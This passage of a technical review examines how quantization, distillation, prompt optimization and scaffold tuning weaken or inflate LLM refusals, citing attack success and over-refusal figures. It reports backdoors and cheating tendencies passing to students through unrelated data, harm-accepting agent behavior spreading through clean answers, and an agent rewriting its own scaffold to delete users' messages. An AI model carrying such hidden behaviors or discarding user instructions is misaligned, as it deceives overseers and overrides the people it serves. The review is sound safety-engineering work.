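In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conclude that every quantization method they tested makes models less safe. *Silent Alarm* (2026), however, cites earlier work in which moderate 4-bit quantization preserved or improved trustworthiness. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers tested.

Bit-width is the most obvious difference. AWQ raised the attack success rate of Chen and colleagues' version of Llama-2-7B from 0.3% to 10.5% at 8 bits, 17.4% at 4 bits and 38.6% at 2 bits. The harm at 8 bits was much smaller in other tests. Al Hakim and colleagues tried two 8-bit formats on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and attack success rates changed by at most one percentage point, sometimes downward.

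Quantization can also increase over-refusal. With a 2-bit cache, Yi-1.5-9B, one of the models Xu and colleagues tested, lost the ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. It wrongly refused 85% of harmless prompts, up from 2%, and complied with more than half of the harmful ones it used to refuse.

The method matters as much as the number of bits. Kharinaev and colleagues tested three 4-bit methods on 1,067 difficult requests. QUIK, which leaves the most important weights unrounded, was the safest of the three on LLaMA-3.1-8B, with 93.3% safe answers against 93.1% for the original, but the least safe on Mistral-7B, with 76.4% against 84.8%. LLaMA was also safer when rounded to 2 bits with AQLM than to 4 bits with QUIP#.

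Several of the methods in *Q-resafe* also train the model, so their results combine the effects of rounding and training. Even at 8 bits and with harmless training data, these methods raised Llama-2's attack success rate from 0.3% to between 15% and 42%. Rounding to 8 bits is so mild that training probably caused much of the increase, although the 10.5% rate for AWQ, which involves no training, suggests that training wasn't the only cause. When the researchers instead used ten examples of harmful requests with harmful answers, the rate at 4 bits reached 71% to 85%. An engineer should therefore check the data used in a quantization step as carefully as any other training data.

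Test conditions can also exaggerate the effect of quantization. The worst AWQ result in *Q-resafe* is 42.4% compliance at 4 bits, which Chen and colleagues measured while varying the model's sampling settings as a form of attack. Under the same settings, the unquantized model already complied with 25.1% of requests, so comparing 42.4% with the 0.3% measured without the attack overstates the effect of quantization.

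Larger models generally withstand more rounding. The 68-point loss of refusals was in a model with 1 billion parameters, while a 7-billion-parameter Mistral lost 12 points with the same method. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the 24-billion-parameter Mistral-Small withstood a 4-bit cache, but Mistral-7B did not. Even so, the much larger Qwen-2.5-72B lost 98% of its refusals at 2 bits. Models of similar size can also differ. Gemma-2-9B was safe down to 3 bits, while Qwen-2.5-7B was already failing at 6.

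Most tests are in English, where the damage tends to be smallest. When Al Hakim and colleagues quantized Qwen-2.5-7B with GPTQ, the share of safe answers fell by 0.1 percentage points in English, 6.8 in Korean and 9.1 in Arabic. A worst-case limit across languages would detect the larger drops.

### Floating-point formats in production

Many companies now serve large models in floating-point formats. These formats store each number with an exponent and a fraction, so the values they can represent are close together near zero and farther apart for large numbers. FP8 uses 8 bits per number. Nvidia's NVFP4 uses 4 bits per number, plus one shared scale for every 16 numbers. According to *ReSET* (2026), recent Nvidia chips calculate directly in NVFP4, at about four times the speed of 16-bit arithmetic.

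Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal figures for a 501-billion-parameter model in both formats, far larger than the models in the studies above. The company's tests count an answer as safe if the model refuses or redirects the conversation.

| Version of Beam | Size of weights (GiB) | Harmful requests refused or redirected | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
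| 16 bits | 934 | 88.9% | 81.5% |
| FP8 | 469 | 89.7% | 81.6% |
| NVFP4 | about 274 | 88.5% | 82.1% |

The FP8 version needed no calibration data. The procedure divides each channel by its largest absolute value, multiplies by 448 (the largest number the format can hold), and rounds. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each word passes through only a few of many specialist blocks. The engineers were more selective for the NVFP4 version, rounding only those blocks, which hold most of the weights, and leaving the attention layers at 16 bits. They calibrated it mostly on software-engineering sessions. They chose among rounding recipes by comparing the quantized model's word probabilities with the original's, so refusals did not influence the choice.

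This is good evidence that careful 4-bit quantization of a very large model can leave its average refusal rate almost unchanged. Beam's NVFP4 version would pass a relative limit of one percentage point. But the published rates combine all areas of harm, so they cannot rule out negative flips or a larger drop in one area.

Xu and colleagues got a much worse result from FP8 in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. When vLLM stored Qwen-2.5-7B's cache in FP8, the model lost 7.1% of its refusals with a variant of the format that has three fraction bits, and 30.3% with one that has two. Al Hakim and colleagues had converted the same model's weights and activations to FP8, and its attack success rate rose only from 3.2% to 3.5%, though on a different test. An engineer could therefore test the quantized weights, find nothing wrong, and then lose refusals by changing a memory setting in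 the serving software, so the safety test has to run on the full configuration that customers will use.

*ReSET* notes that errors from 4-bit quantization can accumulate over a long chain of reasoning. This may affect the safety of agents in ways that single-turn refusal tests would miss.

### Remedies and where they act

CAQ changes the objective to a loss that compares the next-word probabilities of three models: the quantized model (p_Q), the fine-tuned model it came from (p_FT), and the pre-trained model before fine-tuning (p_PT).

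L = KL(p_FT ‖ p_Q) − α · KL(p_PT ‖ p_Q)

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The first term pulls the quantized model toward the fine-tuned one, and Wee and colleagues calculate it over the 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) to which the fine-tuned model assigns the highest probability. The second term pushes the quantized model away from the pre-trained one, over the 500 tokens on which the two reference models differ most. They set α to 0.75. The optimizer adjusts only the transformation T. This takes 26 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 22 for OSTQuant.

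The method needs no examples of harmful requests, but this makes its target vague, since the difference between a fine-tuned model and its pre-trained version includes tone and formatting as well as refusals. When Wee and colleagues applied the method to the whole vocabulary with α = 1, perplexity rose to 69,031. The optimizer can lower this version of the loss without limit by driving toward zero the probability of any word that the pre-trained model favors more than the fine-tuned one does. They mistakenly argue in their appendix that the loss is lowest when the quantized model matches the fine-tuned one exactly. Restricting the method to 500 words kept it stable in their tests.

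Critical weight protection leaves the objective alone and exempts selected weights from rounding. Al Hakim and colleagues score each weight w by

SafeScore(w) = I_safe(w) − β · I_gen(w)

where I_safe measures how sharply the model's loss on a set of harmful prompts responds to a change in that weight, and I_gen measures the same for ordinary instructions. They add a similar score for fairness, keep the top 60% of weights at 16 bits, and round the rest to 4. This lowers the attack success rate of Llama-3.1-8B on Do-Not-Answer to 4.3%, compared with 6.0% under plain AWQ and 6.1% before quantization.

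Protecting 60% of the weights gives up most of the savings. With those weights at 16 bits and the rest at 4, the average is 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, so the model shrinks to 70% of its original size, compared with 25% if every weight were stored at 4 bits. Protecting only 20% shrinks it to 40%, and the attack success rate was still 4.8%. Some of the gains are also hard to interpret. The share of safe answers in Korean was 15% for the original model and 66% for the protected one, and leaving weights unchanged cannot explain an improvement over the original.

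Xu and colleagues choose which layers of the cache to protect by rounding one layer at a time and counting how many refusals flip. In Qwen-2.5-7B, rounding the first layer alone to 3 bits flipped 69% of them. Keeping the first two layers at 16 bits and the rest at 4 reduced the loss of refusals from 90.3% to 1.9% and used 7% more cache memory.

Q-resafe repairs a model after quantization. For each prompt, it collects one answer from the original model and one from the quantized model, then trains the quantized model to prefer the original's answer. It updates only the weights that matter most for safety, again the top 60%. On Llama-2-7B at 4 bits, this took 1.2 hours of computing and gave an attack success rate of 1.8%. Updating every weight took 2.1 hours and gave a rate of 1.6%. Because the original's answer always counts as the better one, the training can also copy the original's mistakes.

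Q-realign, by Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, addresses damage from an earlier step. Companies often fine-tune a model on their own data before quantizing it, and this can weaken refusals even when the data is harmless. The method first finds, for each layer of the original safe model, a linear boundary between the activations that harmful and harmless prompts produce. It then chooses the rounding parameters to minimize one of two losses, depending on the prompt:

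- For a harmless prompt, the loss is the reconstruction error, ‖Wh − Ŵĥ‖².
- For a harmful prompt, the loss is λ · log(1 + exp(−(v·ĥ + b))), which shrinks as the activation moves deeper into the harmful side of the boundary, where the original model would refuse.

Here h is an activation, hats mark quantized values, v and b define the boundary, and λ is the weight of the safety term. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on data that was 5% harmful, which gave it a harmful score of 40.4. Quantizing it to 8 bits with Q-realign reduced the score to 7.9, while accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 48.0% to 47.2%. They have tested the method only on models with up to 9 billion parameters.

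| Method | Where it acts | How safety enters | What stays exactly fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAQ | Objective before rounding | Loss term | No safety property |
| Critical weight protection | Choice of weights to round | Constraint on weights | Protected weights |
| Q-resafe | Training after rounding | Loss term and constraint on weights | Weights outside the selected set |
| Q-realign | Choice of rounding parameters | Loss term | No safety property |

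Critical weight protection and Q-resafe do impose constraints, but on a model's weights rather than its behavior, so a model can satisfy them and still comply with more harmful requests than before. CAQ and Q-realign include safety as part of a weighted sum, so a gain in accuracy can offset a loss of refusals.

None of the four methods enforces a limit on the attack success rate, but an engineer can add one for quantization without new mathematics, because there are usually only a handful of candidate formats. The retailer can produce an 8-bit version, a 4-bit version and one that protects a few layers, run its 400 test requests on each, and deploy the smallest one that stays within its limits on both harmful compliance and over-refusal.

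## Distillation: which safety behavior reaches the smaller model

Quantization slightly changes the weights of the original network. Distillation replaces that network with a different one, so the effect on safety depends on what the new network was like beforehand. If the retailer picks a small model that has had only pre-training, the model has to learn every refusal from the teacher. If the small model's developer has already trained it to refuse, distillation may erase those refusals. Evidence about one case is of little use in predicting the other.

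### What the student imitates

In the standard method, the student reads a training text, and at each word the software compares its probabilities for the next word with two targets:

L = (1 − α) · H(y, p_S) + α · KL(p_T ‖ p_S)

Here y is the actual next word, p_S and p_T are the student's and the teacher's probabilities, and α is the weight given to the teacher. The ground-truth term H equals −log p_S(y), which is small when the student gives y a high probability. The KL term is small when the student's whole distribution resembles the teacher's. If the teacher gives "refund" 70% and "credit" 25%, the student learns that both words are plausible, which the text alone would not show. Engineers often divide both models' scores by a temperature above 1 before converting them to probabilities, so that the teacher's less likely choices count for more.

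Developers who cannot see a teacher's probabilities collect its written answers and train the student on them as ordinary text. With or without the probabilities, the student practices only on text that somebody else wrote. If it later begins a reply to a fraudster with "Sure, here is a draft", it has had no practice in recovering, because the teacher never started that way. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers during training and the teacher supplies its probabilities at every word, including words that follow a bad start.

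On-policy methods usually reverse the KL term as well, which matters for safety. Suppose the agent's reply to a fraud request can open in only three ways:

| Opening | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry" | 50% | 40% | 99.98% |
| "I can't" | 49.99% | 40% | 0.01% |
| "Sure" | 0.01% | 20% | 0.01% |
| Forward KL(p_T ‖ p_S) | | 0.22 | 3.91 |
| Reverse KL(p_S ‖ p_T) | | 1.34 | 0.69 |

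Forward KL is lower for student A than for student B, even though A starts to comply one time in five, because forward KL mainly penalizes a student for rarely producing outputs that the teacher often produces. Reverse KL is lower for B because it penalizes a student for producing outputs that the teacher almost never produces. *PolicyAlign* (2026) uses reverse KL for this reason.

### Does the student inherit the teacher's safety?

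A student model can score well without copying much of its teacher's behavior. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained more than 4,000 models and compared students with controls trained without the teacher. Training on a uniform distribution often improved accuracy more than training on the teacher's probabilities. Where students became more like their teachers, agreement rose most on inputs the teacher got wrong. This may be partly because a competent control already agrees with the teacher on most right answers, which leaves little room for agreement to rise there. The models were also image and audio classifiers and very small language models, so the result is only a warning for the retailer, whose teacher mishandles 12 harmful requests.

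Among larger language models, distillation has produced both students that became less safe and students that refuse too much. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), jailbreaks succeeded against the teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, only 3.1% of the time, but students trained on its responses became less safe. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports that students of reasoning models refused 32% of harmless prompts in an ethics test, compared with 0.5% for ordinary instruction-tuned models. According to *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), the safety gap between teacher and student does not follow the teacher's size or capability.

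The way the student learns seems to matter more. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a teacher whose developers had built safety into pre-training by rewriting dangerous web pages as safe text or refusals. The student was the same size but had ordinary pre-training. All the models also received the same conventional safety training. Shang and colleagues then trained each model on school mathematics, which is unrelated to safety, and measured attack success before and after.

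| Model | Attack success before math training | Attack success after | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |
| Student, safety training only | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
| Student, distilled on the teacher's text | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5% |
| Student, distilled on-policy | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |

The two distilled students were almost indistinguishable before the math training, and both would have passed any limit the retailer might set. Only the on-policy student kept most of its safety after that training, so a refusal rate doesn't show how well the refusals will survive further training.

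The advantage shrank when the student came from another model family. Llama-3-8B ended at 11.9%, compared with 16.7% with safety training alone. The original student lost its advantage once a fifth or more of the later training data was harmful. Shang and colleagues could test only one teacher because few developers have released models with safety built into pre-training.

### Does a safe student stay safe?

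In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) started with three small models that already refused most harmful requests and distilled a larger model from the same family into each. They trained on 11,435 examples from Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 harmless instructions with answers. The training loss gave equal weight to matching the ground-truth answers and matching the larger model.

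They ran everything in two formats. One used the chat template, the special markers for where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. The other used plain headings, "Instruction" and "Response". They then ran the safety tests on every student in the chat format, as in deployment. The table gives attack success rates on two of the four tests.

| Student | Test | Before | After, plain format | After, chat template |
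|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

The chat template was again the worse choice on AdvBench and JailbreakBench, but the changes were smaller. The largest was Qwen's rise from 2.8% to 11% on JailbreakBench.

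Harmless data clearly does not protect a student's refusals. It is less certain whether the plain format does, because the students trained with it also learned less. Gemma's score for matching reference answers rose from 22.4 to 30.2 with the chat template but only to 23.6 without it. Budathoki and colleagues reply that less learning does not always mean fewer harmful answers, and point to a LLaMA student that learned less than a conventionally fine-tuned one but complied more often. Their own cross-check raises a stronger objection. When they ran SORRY-Bench in the plain format, the Gemma student trained in that format complied with 41.0% of requests, up from 19.9% before distillation. Some of the damage therefore did not show up in the main test, which used a different format.

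Mixing the formats is a poor compromise. With half the examples in each format, Gemma gained nearly all of the task improvement, but its SORRY-Bench rate still reached 38.9%.

Budathoki and colleagues also gave teacher and student different formats, and concluded that the student's template is the main cause of the loss. Their figures suggest something else:

| Student's format | Teacher's format | Gemma, SORRY-Bench | LLaMA, HarmBench |
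|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 19.2% | 29.8% |
| Plain | Chat | 16.9% | 11.4% |
| Chat | Plain | 18.3% | 13.4% |
| Chat | Chat | 51.4% | 39.8% |

Both mismatched rows stay close to the rates before distillation, which were 16.0% and 12.2%. If the student's template were the cause, the third row would instead look like the fourth. For LLaMA, even a matched pair of plain formats does more harm than either mismatch.

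One plausible explanation is that a mismatched teacher stops the student from learning much. Fine-tuning the small Gemma in the chat format without a teacher resulted in a SORRY-Bench rate of 53.2%. The mismatched run in the third row included the same ground-truth term at half weight and did almost no damage, so the teacher's term seems to have limited how much the student learned. Task scores for the mismatched runs would settle this, but the study doesn't report them.

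Some of the small model's new compliance with unsafe requests may also have come from the teachers. Budathoki and colleagues fine-tuned the teachers before distillation, and in a separate test, chat-format fine-tuning raised Gemma-2-9B's compliance rate on SORRY-Bench from 12.1% to 46.4%.

Measurements of the students' activations are consistent with their behavior. Budathoki and colleagues compared each student's refusal direction, the direction in activation space that separates harmful from harmless prompts, before and after distillation. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between the two was 0.99 after plain training and 0.53 after chat training, where 1 means the direction did not change.

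### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also pick up a teacher's traits from data that never mentions them. Cloud, Le and colleagues called this subliminal learning in a 2025 paper of that name. In one experiment, they told a teacher model in its system prompt that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every output that contained anything but numbers, then trained a student on the rest. The student named owls as its favorite animal far more often than it had before the training.

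*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. The system prompt shifts the teacher's activations in a certain direction, which slightly changes the digits it outputs. A student with the same starting weights can reproduce those digits by shifting its activations the same way, and this shift also produces the preference for owls. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) adds that each example contributes very little, but the contributions point the same way and accumulate, while random differences mostly cancel.

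Researchers disagree about how often this happens in practice. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the effect only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights, and not when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on context. One student model named wolves 50.4% of the time when the system prompt matched the one in training, and 12.9% with an empty prompt, close to the 8.9% before training. Nief and colleagues therefore call the effect fragile. But LoRA is very common, and a deployed agent may well keep the system prompt it had in training.

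Researchers also disagree on whether teacher and student must share a base model for traits to transfer. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) detected transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, but such transfer can be weak. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), students were trained on a million number sequences generated by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. A Qwen student then named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in only a few percent.

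Favorite animals are harmless, but *Beyond Owls* (2026) passed on a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a trigger sets off, and a tendency to cheat on agent tasks. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much of a teacher's lost safety reaches the student. They weakened a teacher by subtracting its refusal direction from its activations, had it answer up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and trained a copy of the original model on the answers. A control student learned from the unweakened teacher's answers to the same prompts. The transfer ratio is

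τ = (ASR of student − ASR of control student) / (ASR of weakened teacher − ASR of original teacher)

where ASR is the attack success rate. Zero means that nothing passed to the student, and one means that all of it did. The most heavily weakened Qwen2.5-7B teacher complied with 92% of harmful requests, up from 4%. Its student complied with 60%, against 6% for the control, so τ = 54 / 88 = 0.61.

Llama-2-7B kept refusing until its teacher was more compliant. When the teacher complied with 45% of requests, the student complied with only 5%, and the ratio did not rise clearly above zero until the teacher reached 94%. König and colleagues used 100 test prompts. They did not try subtracting a random direction as a control, so some of the transfer may come from altering the teacher in any way rather than from removing its refusals.

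### Imprinting through correct answers

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, tested distillation across model families with a more ordinary training set than number lists, namely correct answers to science questions. They made a harm-accepting and a harm-avoiding teacher from Qwen3-32B, using 22 short scenarios in which an agent must choose between its goal and someone's welfare. Both teachers answered the same science questions, and Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version had answered correctly. The data contained no harmful requests or refusals.

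The students then acted as agents in new scenarios where reaching a business goal risked hurting people. Granite-4.1-8B, an IBM model, avoided the harm 51.5% of the time after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and 28.1% after learning from the harm-accepting one. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 58.7% and 31.0%. The effect was weaker with teachers made from a Mistral model, and almost absent in Granite.

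The students of the two teachers showed no consistent difference on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. A company that tested only refusals would miss the change, which is in what an agent does when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. On-policy distillation, in which the teachers only scored text the student wrote, still passed on the trait, but less strongly.

This limits what data filtering can achieve, because a filter judges each example by its content, and here the content is correct and harmless. Tang and Yen found part of the signal in about 2% of word positions, where the two teachers would have chosen different words. These were ordinary words, such as "how" and "rather". Leaving those positions out of the loss cut the gap between Granite's two versions from 23.5 to 9.5 percentage points, but Qwen's only from 27.7 to 19.6. Finding the positions also requires a second teacher with the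 opposite disposition, and a company that doesn't suspect a problem won't have one. Having another model paraphrase the answers did not remove the gap.

The retailer should keep filtering the data because this removes explicit instructions for fraud, but a clean data set is not evidence that the student is safe. The retailer also needs to test the teacher's behavior before using it to generate data. A well-behaved teacher can help, since the harm-avoiding one made its students more careful than they were before distillation.

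### Repairing the student

Further safety training can make a student model more vulnerable to attack. When Tang and Yen fine-tuned the Qwen student of the harm-accepting teacher on safety data, the attack success rate on HarmBench rose from 20.5% to 60%. Training it to prefer the better of two answers brought the rate down to 4%, compared with 7% for a student of the unmodified teacher after the same training. The first student was therefore safer on HarmBench, but it avoided harm in only 39% of the agent scenarios, compared with 52% for the other.

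SafeSteer, by Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, uses on-policy distillation to strengthen refusals while changing as little else as possible. The teacher is a modified copy of the student. Li and colleagues compute the refusal direction d from 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions, then add it to the activations h at one layer, at every word:

h* = h + d

The modified copy refuses almost every request, including a question about how to clean a showerhead. It would be a terrible agent, but it gives a consistent signal of what refusing looks like.

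The next step finds the words that matter for refusing. The teacher answers harmless instructions, and at each of the first few tokens the software computes, for every token v in the vocabulary,

Δ(v) = log(p_T(v) / p_0(v))

where p_0 is the unmodified model's probability. The 200 tokens with the highest values each get a vote, and the 50 with the most votes overall form the safety set S. With only the first token of each answer, the set consists of openings such as "Sorry". With seven, it also includes words such as "illegal" and "harmful", which give the reason for refusing.

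Finally, the student writes eight answers to each of 100 harmful prompts, and training lowers this loss at every token:

L = Σ p_S(v) · log(p_S(v) / p_T(v)), summed over the tokens v in S

This loss is reverse KL over 50 tokens, with the rest of the vocabulary left out. With that omission, each term p · log(p/q) is lowest at p = q/e, so raising a refusal word above about 37% of the teacher's probability does not lower the loss. This may help explain why the student does not become as extreme as its teacher. When Li and colleagues rescaled the 50 probabilities to add up to one, Qwen2.5-7B refused more, but its average score on general tests fell by three points.

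Li and colleagues measured over-refusal on 805 harmless instructions by searching the answers for phrases such as "I cannot".

| Model | SORRY-Bench attack success, before → after | Harmless requests refused, before → after | Harmless requests the teacher refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 6.8% → 5.9% | 2.2% → 4.0% | 96.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.3% → 7.3% | 1.4% → 2.7% | 94.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.6% → 18.9% | 2.1% → 2.2% | 100% |
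| Llama-3-8B | 17.3% → 17.1% | 1.6% → 1.2% | 99.9% |

The teacher's tendency to refuse everything hardly transferred to the students, probably because they were trained only on harmful prompts. The students refused few harmless instructions, but the rate nearly doubled in both Qwen models, which also gained the most in safety. Li and colleagues conclude that the students do not over-refuse, though they tested this only with everyday instructions. An honest customer question that resembles a false damage claim would be a harder test.

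The loss in ability depends on how the model picks its words. When each model always chose the most probable next word, Qwen2.5-7B's average score on general tests rose slightly and the other three models' averages fell by less than a point. With random sampling, Llama-3.2-3B's average fell from 60.1 to 55.6, mostly because of lower scores in mathematics and programming.

The method also depends heavily on its teacher. When Li and colleagues instead selected the tokens from the unmodified Llama-3-8B's answers, the set filled up with line breaks, and attack success on JailbreakBench rose from 1% to 75%. *EOPSA* (2026) describes another weakness of on-policy teachers that rely on written safety guidelines. Their guidance breaks down once a student's answer has gone far enough in an unsafe direction, so EOPSA applies the teacher's corrections selectively instead of at every word.

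SafeSteer needs a model that can already refuse. Li and colleagues tested it only on unmodified released models of up to 8 billion parameters, and nobody has yet shown that it repairs a student that distillation has weakened. If the student's refusal direction has turned as far as Gemma's did, the retailer would do better to compute the direction before distilling and save it. Budathoki and colleagues found some support for this when they added the original direction back into their plain-format students. Attack success fell in all three families, for instance from 12.5% to zero in Qwen, though on only 40 prompts.

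Like the repairs for quantization, SafeSteer puts safety into a loss. It doesn't limit the final risk, whereas fine-tuning under a chance constraint would. The retailer still has to run its 400 requests on the student, add some agent scenarios in which nobody asks for anything harmful, and repeat the tests after rounding the student's weights.

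## Prompt compilation and scaffold tuning: losing safety with the model unchanged

After the retailer has distilled and rounded its model, the last two steps don't change the weights. Prompt compilation changes the text that the model reads, and scaffold tuning changes the code that calls the model. If the agent then refuses fewer harmful requests, the cause is in the prompt or the code, and the retailer can undo the change by restoring a few files. But a developer who has just tested the model may see no reason to test it again when only a prompt has changed.

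### How prompt optimizers choose a prompt

MIPROv2 and GEPA are two common prompt optimizers. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, introduced MIPRO, the predecessor of MIPROv2. It works in three stages:

1. The optimizer runs the agent on training tasks and scores the results with the metric. Runs that score above a threshold become candidate worked examples for the prompt.
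2. A second language model writes candidate instructions. It receives summaries of the data and the program, some successful runs, and earlier instructions with their scores.
3. A statistical procedure predicts which combination of instructions and examples will score well, tries it on a small batch of tasks, and updates its predictions. From time to time the optimizer scores the leading combinations on the whole training set, and it finally returns the best of these.

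The first stage matters for safety because only high-scoring runs can become examples. If the retailer's metric counts every refusal as an unresolved case, no example will contain a refusal. But a run in which the agent gave out another customer's address may qualify, and the compiled prompt would then include a demonstration of the violation.

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, uses more of the information in each run. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, keep a pool of prompts and repeat the following loop:

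1. Pick a prompt from the pool and run the agent with it on a small batch of training tasks.
2. Give a language model the prompt, the full records of the runs, their scores and any written feedback from the grader, and ask it for a revised prompt.
3. Run the revised prompt on the same batch, and discard it unless the average score improves.
4. Score a successful revision on every validation task and add it to the pool.

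When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score. Across six tasks, GEPA did 6% better on average than a standard reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights, and needed up to 35 times fewer runs.

The first step does not simply pick the prompt with the best average. GEPA finds the best prompts for each validation task separately, drops any prompt that another one matches everywhere and beats somewhere, and picks among the rest in proportion to how many tasks each is best at. Suppose the retailer has four validation conversations, and its metric gives full credit for a correct refusal:

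| Prompt | Late delivery | Broken vase | Order change | Another customer's address (correct answer: refuse) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

GEPA drops C because B is at least as good on every task. A is among the best on two tasks and B on three, so A has a two-in-five chance of being the next prompt to revise. A, which protects customers' addresses, therefore stays in the pool, and a later revision of it might also handle the vase and the order change. If no revision does so before the budget runs out, GEPA returns B.

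The optimizer can also add safety instructions. *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) reproduces a GEPA prompt that tells the model to refuse harmful requests briefly while still meeting harmless formatting demands. Only a test can show whether such an instruction changes the refusal rate. The metric matters far more than the choice of optimizer. When the metric rewarded harm, MIPROv2 and GEPA made the answers of every model in *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (2026) more dangerous. *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (2025) warns that badly specified feedback can have a similar effect without anyone noticing.

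Even a good metric covers only the cases in the validation set. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) points out that GEPA and a similar optimizer, SkillOpt, assume that gains on the validation data carry over to new cases.

### How scaffold optimizers rewrite the code

The two kinds of search overlap. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) applied GEPA to whole coding agents, and one of the winning versions had changes to the source code that runs the agent's commands.

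*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) is designed to search over code. It represents a workflow as a program that calls a language model several times. The search can change the prompts and the order of the calls, while the model, its randomness setting and its output format stay fixed. It can also insert ready-made building blocks, such as one that reviews and revises an answer, or an "ensemble" that generates several answers and combines them or picks one.

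AFlow starts from a blank template and builds a tree in which every node is a complete workflow. In each round it selects an existing workflow, has a language model modify it, runs the result several times on validation problems, and stores the score along with a note of what changed. The probability of selecting workflow i is

P(i) = λ/n + (1 − λ) · exp(α(sᵢ − s_max)) / Σⱼ exp(α(sⱼ − s_max))

where n is the number of workflows under consideration, sᵢ is the score of workflow i, and s_max is the best score. With λ = 0.2, one choice in five ignores the scores, which helps the search escape dead ends. A larger α makes the other choices favor high scorers more strongly.

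The way AFlow selects validation problems could hide a loss of safety. Before the search begins, it runs the blank template five times on the validation problems and keeps those whose scores vary most. This saves money, because problems with constant scores do little to distinguish good workflows from bad. But a fraud request that the agent refuses every time also has a constant score, so AFlow would drop it from the validation set. A later workflow could then start complying with the request without lowering its score.

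*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* uses a simpler loop. The agent starts with a 49-line Python scaffold. In each round it attempts 60 tasks, reads the complete records and scores, and can then rewrite any part of the scaffold. The surrounding software checks that the new version runs and stays within a limit on added lines, but doesn't compare its scores with the old version's.

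Some edits had serious side effects. The model GPT-5.6 Luna added code to delete older messages from long conversations, then made the deletion more aggressive in later rounds. The code always kept the system prompt and the task description, but it could delete later user messages. Mainly for this reason, the final scaffold scored 9 points below the original 49-line scaffold. In the retailer's agent, similar code could delete a customer's instruction not to cancel an order while leaving every written rule in place.

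### Three attempts and a selector

*Your Agent May Misevolve* measured how such a search affects refusals. The researchers used AFlow to improve a coding agent's score on HumanEval. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-72B, and its starting workflow had a single step that generated an answer. After 20 rounds, they took the workflow with the best HumanEval score and tested it on RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests for malicious code such as viruses and ransomware.

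| | Initial workflow | Optimized workflow | Optimized, with a safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Attack success rate | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

Refusals fell from 58 requests to 9, and successful attacks rose from 87 to 133. Nothing in the optimized workflow refers to safety. It generates three answers independently, and an ensemble step picks one. The researchers found that this step tended to pick the more detailed answer. In one case, it picked a program that contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed a message simulating the contact.

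Picking the more complete answer is sensible on programming problems, but on harmful requests it works against refusals, which are the least complete answers. If the selector always picks code over a refusal, the workflow refuses only when all three attempts do. If each attempt independently refused 36.3% of the time, all three would refuse in 0.363³ = 4.8% of cases, close to the observed 5.6%. The match may be partly luck, because the researchers used a low randomness setting, which makes repeated attempts at the same request similar. AFlow can also change the prompts for the individual attempts, which may account for some of the drop in refusals.

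Most of the loss remained even when the ensemble step was told to pay attention to safety (last column). One likely reason is that a selector cannot pick a refusal when the three attempts include none.

The same building block could make an agent safer. Suppose the retailer's agent has a 90% chance of refusing a fraud request on each of three independent attempts. A selector that picks a drafted claim over a refusal whenever one is available lowers the refusal rate to 0.9³ ≈ 73%. A selector that refuses if any attempt does raises it to 99.9%, but also raises over-refusal from 5% to 14%. A search that scores only completed tasks will favor the first selector.

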